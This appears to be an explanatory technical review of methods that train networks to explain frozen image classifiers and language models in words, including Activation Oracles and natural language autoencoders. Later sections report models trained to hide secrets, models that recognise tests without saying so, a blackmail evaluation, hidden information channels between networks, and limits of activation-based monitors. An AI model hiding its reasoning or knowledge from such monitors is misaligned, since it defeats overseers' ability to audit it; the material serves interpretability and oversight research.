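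A separate comparison did use evidence from the classifier. A multimodal language model received the words and image regions that LIME had marked as important to VisualBERT, and ranked three explanations by how well they reflected those words and regions. The average scores, out of a maximum of 2, were 1.08 for CAuSE and 0.98 for the text-only explainer on Hateful Memes, 1.15 and 0.96 on e-SNLI-VE, and 1.01 and 0.87 on VQA-X. These advantages are small, and LIME's marks may be wrong. Each ranking should also distribute three points among the explainers, so the three averages should add up to 3, but they total only 2.78 on e-SNLI-VE and 2.73 on VQA-X.

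### What the theorem covers

*CAuSE* presents a theorem that if the copied head is identical to the classifier's head, the explainer as a whole is a causal abstraction of the classifier. The proof requires the text pathway, $F = A \circ \text{GPT-2} \circ \psi$, to return the classifier's vector $c$ unchanged, so that $F(c) = c$. The copied head then receives the same input as the original head, and every intervention on one has a counterpart in the other. *CAuSE* argues that the swap loss forces $F(c) = c$, and proves this for an idealised case in which $c$ consists of two numbers and the heads have equal, fixed weights.

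The objections that follow are not in the paper or in any published reply to it, but they can be checked against its equations. To begin with, the proof fails even in the idealised case. Suppose each head has two labels and uses the two numbers directly as their scores, and suppose the pathway adds 1 to both:

$$F(c_1, c_2) = (c_1 + 1,\; c_2 + 1)$$

Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so (2, 1) and (3, 2) both give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The heads also agree after any swap, because each number taken from another input is 1 higher in the copy too. So the imitation, swap and weight-matching losses are all zero, even though the pathway has changed the vector. The proof lists three ways to satisfy its equations and rules out two, but it omits this one.

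A weaker theorem might be enough to close that gap, since the outputs still agree. The harder problem is that the theorem isn't about the sentence. If an engineer removed GPT-2 and connected $c$ directly to the copied head, $F(c) = c$ would hold exactly and the theorem would apply, but there would be no explanation.

Even with GPT-2 in place, the information can bypass the text. The aggregator receives GPT-2's scores for all of the roughly 50,000 entries in its vocabulary, but the user sees only the word chosen at each position. Suppose the scores for "red", "blue" and "green" are 5, 2 and 1 for one photograph and 5, 1 and 2 for another. If GPT-2 always outputs the word with the highest score, it outputs "red" both times, but the aggregator still receives different scores for the two photographs. Over a whole sentence, the scores of words that never appear can easily carry everything in $c$.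 The text loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the probability of each target word and not on how the remaining probability is divided among the other words. The copied head could therefore reproduce every prediction while the user reads a stock phrase.

We don't know whether CAuSE's explainers do this, but a similar problem occurs in explainers that select parts of the input. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the selecting network trains together with the network that predicts from the selection, the selection can encode the prediction. The same problem could occur in CAuSE, which trains GPT-2 together with the aggregator that reads it.

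Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for caution in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights, which can't work out that "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a flexible enough mapping, the models still matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of the swaps. CAuSE pairs the neurons of its two heads one to one, so the result doesn't apply directly to the heads. But the pathway in front of the copied head is a flexible network with hundreds of millions of weights, and agreement after swaps doesn't show that the sentence contributed to it.

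A fairer test would use only the explainer's finished sentence. An engineer could remove the label from it, give the remaining words to a network that had never trained with the explainer, and have it predict how the classifier would respond to a change in the input.

### Returning the explanation to the classifier

CAuSE needs a copied head because its frozen classifier can't read GPT-2's output. If the explanation is itself an image, the classifier can judge it directly. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained an explainer that receives a photograph and produces a mask for every class, with a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep) for each pixel. During training, the masks for the objects in the photograph are combined into one mask $m$, and the frozen classifier receives both the part it keeps and the part it deletes. The loss has four terms:

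$$L = L_{\text{keep}}(x \odot m) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{delete}}\big(x \odot (1 - m)\big) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{smooth}}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and the $\lambda$s weight the terms. The first term is low if the classifier still recognises the objects in the remaining part. The second is low if the classifier assigns similar probabilities to all classes when given the deleted part. Without the area term, the explainer could keep the whole photograph. The last term discourages ragged masks. The photographs' training labels are enough, so nobody has to outline objects by hand.

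The masks are specific to their class. On photographs of cats, the classifier VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 73%. This fell to 61% when only the area in the explainer's cat mask was visible, and to 6% when only the area in its dog mask was visible. When the same explainer network was trained with an earlier loss of this type, the probability was 73% with the cat mask but still 59% with the dog mask, because the masks covered too much.

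The masks can also reveal a shortcut. In a photograph of a train, the mask included the tracks, and Stalder and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to use them because most training photographs of trains show tracks. An explainer trained on human descriptions of trains might never mention the tracks. But one of Stalder and colleagues' evaluations compares the masks with outlines of the objects drawn by people, which lowers a mask's score for including the tracks even if the classifier relied on them.

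The masks are tied directly to the classifier but, like other attributions, they don't explain anything in words. The classifier also never trained on photographs with most of their pixels missing, so its response to them may not show how it uses the same region in a whole photograph. The true labels determine which masks the explainer combines, so Stalder and colleagues assume that the classifier makes few mistakes on its training data.

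*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) turns sentences that explain a chest X-ray classifier's diagnoses into images, so that the classifier can process them. For each diagnosis, the explainer computes a vector that represents a sentence. Another trained network generates an X-ray from that vector, and the frozen classifier processes it. One loss penalizes differences between the classifier's activations for the real X-ray and its average activations for all the X-rays generated for that patient. Another penalizes changes from the classifier's original diagnosis. A third makes the sentence vectors as a group resemble those of real explanations by clinicians, and five examples per diagnosis are enough for this. No X-ray has its own target sentence, so when the classifier is wrong, the explainer isn't trained to reproduce a human explanation of the right diagnosis.

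The results show a small trade-off between matching the classifier and matching the clinicians' sentences. Rio-Torto and colleagues measured how well the findings mentioned in the text matched those the classifier had predicted, as an F1 score out of 100. Adding the loss on activations raised the score from 7.6 to 9.3, and adding the loss on diagnoses raised it to 9.4. Similarity to the clinicians' sentences fell from 50.4 to 47.4. All the F1 scores are very low, however. An explainer trained on a target sentence for every X-ray reached 10.4, although with a different classifier.

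They also masked the part of the X-ray that a vision-language model linked to each explanation. Masking changed 91% to 95% of the diagnoses in every version with a frozen classifier, and the percentage was lowest in the version with both faithfulness losses. The test didn't compare this with masking random regions, so it can't show that the explanations point to what mattered for the diagnosis.

The bypass problem also applies to WeNLEX. The drawing network takes the sentence vector as input, not the words, and the explainer converts the vector into words only after training. Because the two networks train together, they could learn to pass information through the vector that doesn't appear in the sentence.

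### Teaching a student

An explanation of a classifier should help someone predict what the classifier will do. This is the idea behind *Learning to Scaffold*, whose framework Fernandes and colleagues call Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT). The student $S$, with weights $\theta$, learns from the classifier $T$ and the explainer's highlights, and the explainer's weights $\phi$ then change so as to make the student better at imitation:

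$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta \big(L_{\text{sim}} + \beta L_{\text{expl}}\big), \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),\, T(x)\big)$$

$L_{\text{sim}}$ measures how far the student's predictions are from the classifier's, $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the student's focus is from the highlights, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Fully solving the left-hand problem for every change in $\phi$ would take too long, so the researchers approximate it with single training steps. The explainer has few parameters of its own. It learns a weight for each of the classifier's attention heads. The text classifier has 48 heads, and many get a weight of zero.

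Testing the student without highlights prevents the explainer from using them to give away the label at test time. Fernandes and colleagues note that when earlier explainers passed their highlights directly to a student, some learned to encode the label in them, for example by highlighting only punctuation marks. In SMaT, a highlight is useful only if it helps the student learn something that carries over to new inputs.

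On film reviews, students trained on 1,000 examples without explanations gave the same label as the classifier for 83.4% of new reviews. Explanations from the best of five existing attribution methods raised this to 85.7%, and explanations from SMaT raised it to 92.6%. With 2,000 training reviews, SMaT's advantage over the best existing method fell to 1.3 percentage points (92.8% compared with 91.5%). On small photographs, its advantage was at most 0.6 percentage points.

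SMaT's highlights also matched human ones better than any of the existing methods, though it was never trained on human highlights. On a second set of film reviews, it ranked a word people had marked above one they hadn't with probability 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the best of those methods. So a loss based on the classifier's behaviour doesn't have to make explanations less plausible. Faithfulness and plausibility are more likely to conflict when the classifier relies on something people wouldn't, such as the water around a grebe.

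The weakness of this approach is that highlights can help the student learn without being faithful to the classifier. They might direct the student to words that are easy to learn from and usually occur with the classifier's label, even if the classifier relied on other words. SMaT has also produced only highlights so far, and training the student requires extra computation.

### Text built from the classifier's features

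Another approach leaves out human explanations and builds the text from parts of the classifier that affected the prediction. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) does this in separate steps. An attribution method finds the ten most influential neurons in an image classifier. A tool called MILAN describes each neuron in a phrase, based on the training images that activate it most, and a simple rule records where in the current photograph the neuron was active. GPT-4 then turns this list into a few sentences. For one photograph, GPT-4 wrote that the classifier chose "lakeside" because it had detected water in the lower half.

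To test the explanations, Wojciechowski and colleagues asked people to read them and choose up to five neurons from a list of neurons with MILAN's descriptions. Switching off the chosen neurons changed the classifier's prediction in 66% of cases, compared with about 20% when people had read the output of an image captioner or of a system trained to answer and explain visual questions. Some of this gap comes from wording, because the pipeline's text contains MILAN's phrases, so readers could easily find the matching neurons, while the other systems described the same things in different words. In a second test, which didn't depend on the list, people covered the parts of the image that the text mentioned. This changed the prediction in 88% of cases, compared with 50% and 60% for the other systems.

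A reader can check each step of this pipeline, which isn't possible with GPT-2's hidden scores in CAuSE. But each step can introduce errors. The lakeside explanation mentions volcanoes, presumably because MILAN had used that word for a neuron that responds to mountains. In the evaluation of the last step, 8% of the texts contained information that wasn't in the list, and 44% left something out, partly because GPT-4 was told to summarise. Readers found the explanations more convincing than the other systems' but harder to understand than the captions.

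TEXTER, by Yamauchi and colleagues, also starts from influential units, but matches phrases to a synthetic image that activates them. A linear layer translates the classifier's activations into the format used by CLIP, a model trained to pair images with text, and CLIP is then used for the matching. TEXTER can explain any class, not just the predicted one. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER returned "slender antennae" for the stick insect and "slithering through vegetation" for the snake. This suggests that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for parts of an insect.

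The main text scores for TEXTER measure how well its phrases match its own synthetic images. On ResNet-50 its CLIP similarity was 0.227, against 0.207 for the earlier method that translates the whole hidden vector and 0.205 for random phrases. TEXTER selects its phrases to match these images, so the comparison favours it and doesn't test whether the phrases describe what drove the prediction.

TEXTER's developers raise a similar concern themselves. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, write that its reliance on CLIP similarity makes faithfulness "hard to guarantee". Their new method, FaithTrace, measures each phrase's effect on the classifier. It finds the direction $\hat{v}_t$ in which the activations $z$ would have to move to fit the phrase $t$ better, and calculates how quickly the score $g_c$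 of the predicted class would rise along that direction:

$$I_c(t) = \nabla_z g_c(z)^\top \hat{v}_t$$

A negative value means that moving towards the phrase would make the predicted class less likely. With three phrases per image on ResNet-50, the value was negative for 34% of TEXTER's explanations and 8% of FaithTrace's. On one of the transformers, it was negative for 63% of TEXTER's. For a photograph of a brambling, a finch, TEXTER returned phrases about feeding and birdseed, and FaithTrace returned "orange mottled plumage".

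FaithTrace picks the phrases with the highest influence, so it was bound to score highest on influence, but the figures for TEXTER are still concerning. The influence score shows what would raise the class score if there were more of it, which isn't necessarily what produced the class score for this photograph. It also depends on the same translation into CLIP's format as the explanation does, so an error there would affect both.

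In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model suggest phrases for a class, then use CLIP to map where each phrase appears in the images. The method keeps these maps fixed and learns a pattern of activations for each phrase, so that the maps and patterns together reconstruct the frozen classifier's activations. The names are therefore part of the reconstruction, rather than labels added afterwards. Akash and colleagues report that adding or removing the resulting concepts affects the classifier's decisions.

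All three CLIP-based methods can only return phrases from a prepared list. TEXTER and FaithTrace build their lists by asking language models to describe the predicted class and the image. If a classifier uses water to recognise grebes but "water" isn't on the list, none of the methods can return it, however strongly it affected the prediction.

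## How does the method work when the frozen network is a language model?

A language model is a classifier with a very large set of labels, the tokens in its vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every token, and one of them becomes the next piece of text. As with image classifiers, the model being explained, called the target, stays frozen while a second network, the explainer, reads its activations and learns from example explanations. But people usually want to know what the target has inferred about a user, or which of several instructions it is following, rather than why it produced a single token. The explainer therefore receives a question along with the activations and answers in free text.

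The explainer usually starts as a copy of the target. The copy can already write fluently and process vectors of the target's size and format, so it needs no separate module to convert them.

### Questions and answers about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) defined the task as answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. In its training method, LIT, each example combines activations, a question and an answer, and the explainer learns to write the answer. Li and colleagues could often match LIT's answers with a baseline that read only the input.

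Nobody can look at an activation and write down what it means, so Pan and colleagues supply the information themselves. They put an instruction, called the control, in front of an ordinary message and run the target model on the combined text. GPT then writes questions and answers about the control. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reproduces an example in which the control is a request for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The user then asks whether the assistant has a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

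This answer comes from the instruction, and it would be the same if the instruction had not affected the target's output. The data therefore have the same problem as the bird sentences, though in a milder form because the instruction usually does affect what the target writes. An explainer can still learn to recover the instruction's text without learning how the target used it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists generalisation beyond the training data as an open difficulty for LatentQA.

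Training on the LatentQA data generalised better than the data's narrow origin suggests. Karvonen and colleagues trained an explainer only on this data and tested it on models trained to keep a secret. On all three tests, it performed within the standard error of the best existing methods that use a model's internals. However, its performance was sensitive to the training settings. When the target had learned to conceal a user's gender, the explainer identified it 91% of the time with the best learning rate but only 65% with the second-best.

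### Activation Oracles

The full version of Karvonen and colleagues' explainer is called an Activation Oracle. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question. After the explainer's second layer, the program adds one of the target's activations $v$ to the explainer's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

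The fraction rescales $v$ to length 1, and the factor in front gives it the length of $h$. If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 20)$, the program adds $(0, 5)$ to $h$ and gets $(3, 9)$. An activation of $(0, 200)$ would give the same result. The explainer can therefore take activations from different layers, or differences between two activations, without adjustment, but it loses the information in their length. Pan and colleagues had replaced $h$ with $v$ instead of adding the two. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the activations grew too large during training.

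They also expanded the training data to about a million examples of three kinds. The first is the LatentQA set. The second turns seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, the explainer receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens of ordinary text and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This last task needs no annotator or GPT, because the answer is already in the text. When they held the number of examples at 400,000, using 60% of them for this task improved most of the test scores.

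The Activation Oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks. One task used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. The explainer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that uses internals. The secret is only in the target's weights, so an explainer could not have found it by reconstructing the prompt. On another task, where an encoded instruction was hidden in the prompt, the explainer scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method.

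An explainer that names the secret 21% of the time is wrong in most cases, and it doesn't indicate which ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that it isn't trained to express uncertainty and often answers when its confidence is low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same with their own explainers trained on the LatentQA data. Rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. When they asked one explainer about a target's answer on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a reason involving memorable brand names. A question makes confabulation easier because it indicates what kind of answer would sound right.

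### Targets that record what the model did

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, take the example explanations from measurements on the target. In the bird data, the target explanation was $E(x, y)$, which depends on the photograph and its label but on no network. Here it is

$$E = T(M, q)$$

where $M$ is the frozen model, $q$ is a question about it, and $T$ is a procedure that finds the answer by running $M$. Replacing the frozen model would change the training data.

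There are three types of question:

- **Feature descriptions** state which inputs activate a given direction in the target's activations. The reference answer is a phrase, such as "city names" for a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris".
- **Activation patching** asks what happens if an activation from one input replaces the corresponding one from another. The researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", swap in an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the output changes and to what.
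- **Input ablation** asks what happens without part of the input. If a multiple-choice question comes with the hint "B", they delete the hint, run the target again and record the new answer.

The last two types use interventions, so their answers record the target's behaviour. Input ablation is the language-model version of painting out the water behind a grebe and checking whether the label changes. An explainer trained this way would learn to mention the water if removing it changed the label, regardless of what a birdwatcher would have written. The answers to the first type are less directly tied to behaviour, because they describe when a direction is active, not how the target uses it.

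Li, Guo and colleagues also asked whether a model explains itself better than another model does. Each explainer learned to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed frozen, so "explaining itself" means that the explainer started as a copy of that model. The first column below shows how well the explainer's descriptions matched the reference descriptions, as judged by a language model, for directions the explainer hadn't trained on. The other columns show how well the descriptions predicted where a direction would be active, for ordinary activations and for differences between two activations. All scores are out of 100.

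| Explainer | Match with reference | Ordinary activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translator | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained translator | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the nearest training example | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

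The copy did much better than Qwen3-8B and than a Llama model almost nine times its size. Li, Guo and colleagues call this privileged access and report the same pattern for patching and ablation. But two close relatives of the target did about as well as the copy on the first measure, and one of them did so on all three. The large Llama model and Qwen need an extra layer to convert the target's vectors to their own size, and pretraining that layer raised the large model's score on ordinary activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the copy's advantage therefore seems to come from sharing a format with the target, and the researchers also find that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's. These results are a good reason to start from a copy or close relative of the target and to be wary of a larger model from another family.

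Training on such targets also requires little data. The copy matched the nearest-example method with 0.8% of that method's training examples.

### A short list of concepts

An Activation Oracle's answer gives the reader nothing to check it against. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, force the information through a list that a person can inspect. An encoder compares each activation $a$ with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, keeps the 16 that are most strongly active, and converts them back into a vector:

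$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

TopK sets all but the 16 largest values to zero. The decoder, which starts as a copy of the target, receives $a'$ and a question, but not the original activations, and writes the answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its list to a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues first train the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. The target processes 32 tokens, the encoder receives the activations from the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the 16 tokens that follow. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target has assumed about a user, such as marital status. They keep only conversations in which the target's answers to several questions fit the same assumption, so these labels, too, depend partly on the target's behaviour.

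The decoder had not trained on gender or age, but it was about as accurate on them as a LatentQA explainer with access to the full activations. Using the list therefore had little effect on accuracy in this task, although Huang and colleagues found that it reduced performance on some more complex tasks. Performance also depended on learning the concepts together with the decoder, because a decoder that used concepts from an ordinary sparse autoencoder did poorly.

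Huang and colleagues give an example of how the list can support an answer. The target's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety, whereas the decoder's explanation cites legal liability. Concepts described as relating to liability were indeed active. This makes it less likely that the decoder's answer was entirely made up, but it doesn't show that liability caused the refusal. Showing that would require intervening on those concepts.

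The list is also hard to read. The encoder keeps 16 concepts for each token, so a message of 20 tokens can produce 320 entries. An automated system writes the descriptions, and some are odd. For a user the target inferred to be male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder also receives the strength of every active concept, and those numbers could contain information missing from the descriptions.

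### Rebuilding the activation from the text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the kind of model pair that Denamganaï tested, uses the explanation itself as the bottleneck. The explainer's text $z$ has at most a few hundred tokens, and the second model, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation $h$ from it. The explainer's reward is

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation, so the reward is highest when the two match. The common measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect.

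The method still starts from supervised pairs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points, took the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The explainer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This training brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the supervised start, the explanations became gibberish while the FVE kept rising, because nothing in the reward requires readable language. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial explainer also helps keep the explanations readable.

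The reconstructor receives only the finished text, so no information can bypass it through GPT-2's hidden scores, as can happen in CAuSE. Training could still produce a private code between the two networks, in which paragraph order or synonym choice carries information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

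The researchers could also edit an explanation and observe the effect on the target, which is impossible with a bird explainer because its sentence is not converted back into activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the related words to match. The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the target's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the second line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time.

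Adding a vector for "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the target had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The target had to give a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference made odd numbers more common, and worked better than adding a random vector. These experiments show that some of the content in an explanation corresponds to something the target uses, but explanations can still be incomplete. In Denamganaï's test, the descriptions left out the decisive hint.

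### More useful and more confabulated

NLA explanations contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were right more often than statements about details, and that statements recurring at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. Yet removing a true statement hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, which suggests that training should have gradually eliminated the false ones.

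Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased. They had a language model judge each explanation in three ways:

- For usefulness, the judge reads only the explanation and answers questions about the source text, its continuation or the target's response.
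- For confabulation, the judge reads the explanation and the source text, splits the explanation into separate claims, and labels each one supported, unsupported or contradicted.
- For writing quality, the judge reads only the explanation and counts defects such as repetition, unfinished sentences and statements that conflict with each other.

The hardest test of usefulness uses pairs of similar sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book is equally helpful for both, so it gets no credit. At the start of reinforcement learning, the correct answer was about 1.8 to 3 times as probable with the source's own explanation as with the explanation of the other source in the pair. Within a few hundred updates, this ratio rose to between about 3.3 and 11 as the explanations became much more specific to their source.

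Over the same training, the FVE rose together with an index of confabulation and poor writing. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. The index is

$$I(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)} + \frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

where $R$ is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, $D$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of supervised training. Suppose $R$ rises from 70% to 77% and $D$ from 0.6 to 1.5. The two ratios are 1.1 and 2.5, so the index is 1.8, and nearly all of its increase comes from the writing.

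The real runs were probably similar in this respect. Late in training, the confabulation measures had risen by at most 11 percentage points, while writing defects had risen by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to about 1.4 to 1.6. So the correlations are stronger evidence of worsening writing than of increasing confabulation. The correlations are also between quantities that rise during a single run, and any two such quantities will correlate. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction must come with more confabulation.

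The level of confabulation is more worrying than its growth. In the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text:

| Target model | Correct answers about the source | Correct continuation chosen from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
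| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can be useful even if it is mostly unsupported, because a wrong detail may still carry information about the activation. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the explanation gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they indicate that the text is revealing somebody's real name, and two of them resemble the right surname. The reconstructor can use such clues to get closer to the activation, so training rewards the explainer for including them.

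Some of the 76% to 93% of claims counted as unsupported may still describe the activation correctly, because the judge compares claims only with the source text. An activation also encodes things that the text doesn't contain, including the target's predictions about what comes next. A correct claim that the target was about to write "rabbit" would therefore count as unsupported. Lek and colleagues state that their measure concerns support in the source, not the target's internal computation. They don't report how many unsupported claims are correct in this way, but claims that contain invented names clearly are not.

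### A reward for narrowing the possibilities

Lek and colleagues also identify a flaw in the reward. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down, as $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, with equal probability. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to commit to one answer. If it answers "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the errors for the four cases are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The explanation has earned nothing. In general, when activations and answers both have length 1, the lowest average error is

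$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation $z$. Any information that leaves this average unchanged goes unrewarded.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, $x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and the two factors set how much of each it contains. Its task is to work out what noise was added. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the copy alone can't settle which is correct, but the word "horizontal" excludes "up". The explanation now reduces the error, and the explainer gets credit for it. The full reward adds up the errors over noise levels from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation:

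$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise.

Flow-NLA explanations were about as useful as those from the standard reward and contained fewer unsupported claims:

| Target model | Reward | Correct answers about the source | Correct prediction of the target's response (macro-F1) | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects |
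|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The improvement is consistent across the three models, but most claims are still unsupported. It's also unclear why the new reward has this effect. The argument about horizontal and vertical shows that Flow-NLA rewards information that the standard reward misses, but not that invented names should get a lower reward. Lek and colleagues concede that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording. They decided against rewarding agreement with the source text because that would push the explainer towards statements that can't be derived from the activation.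 A single language model assigned all the scores, and Lek and colleagues mention differences between the runs that make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping on reconstruction would be a poor rule for an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. Training until the FVE stops improving would take a very long time, during which the writing deteriorates and unsupported claims may accumulate. Much of the gain in specific information came in the first few hundred updates.

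Lek and colleagues did not test a stopping rule, but an engineer could build one from their three judges. The engineer could run the judges on held-out texts at regular intervals, set a limit on the share of unsupported claims, and keep the most useful version within that limit. Minimising unsupported claims alone would favour vague explanations such as "This text is about a musician", which is well supported but almost useless. The paired-sentence test helps avoid this because a vague explanation scores zero on it.

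Stopping reinforcement learning early can prevent only some of the unsupported claims. If the standard reward raised their share by at most 11 points, then roughly two-thirds or more of the claims were already unsupported when reinforcement learning began. The initial explainer learned from summaries that Claude wrote from the whole text, but it had only one activation to work from, which may not contain the names and quotations in the summary. An explainer trained to produce such details has to make them up when it can't recover them. Different initial explainers can also end up with similar reconstruction but very different plausibility, as Lek and colleagues point out, so the choice of supervised data may matter at least as much as the stopping point.

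### Use in audits and monitoring

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the message contained an obvious clue. This led the auditors to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes, distrusting individual details, and checking any conclusion by other means.

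They also used NLAs to look for signs that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. The method flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and both of the flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those 10, the model's written output never mentioned being tested. The figures are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how confident the model was. The method can also miss cases where the model recognised the test. In a test involving blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned the evaluation.

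Demand for tools that translate activations into text is growing because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
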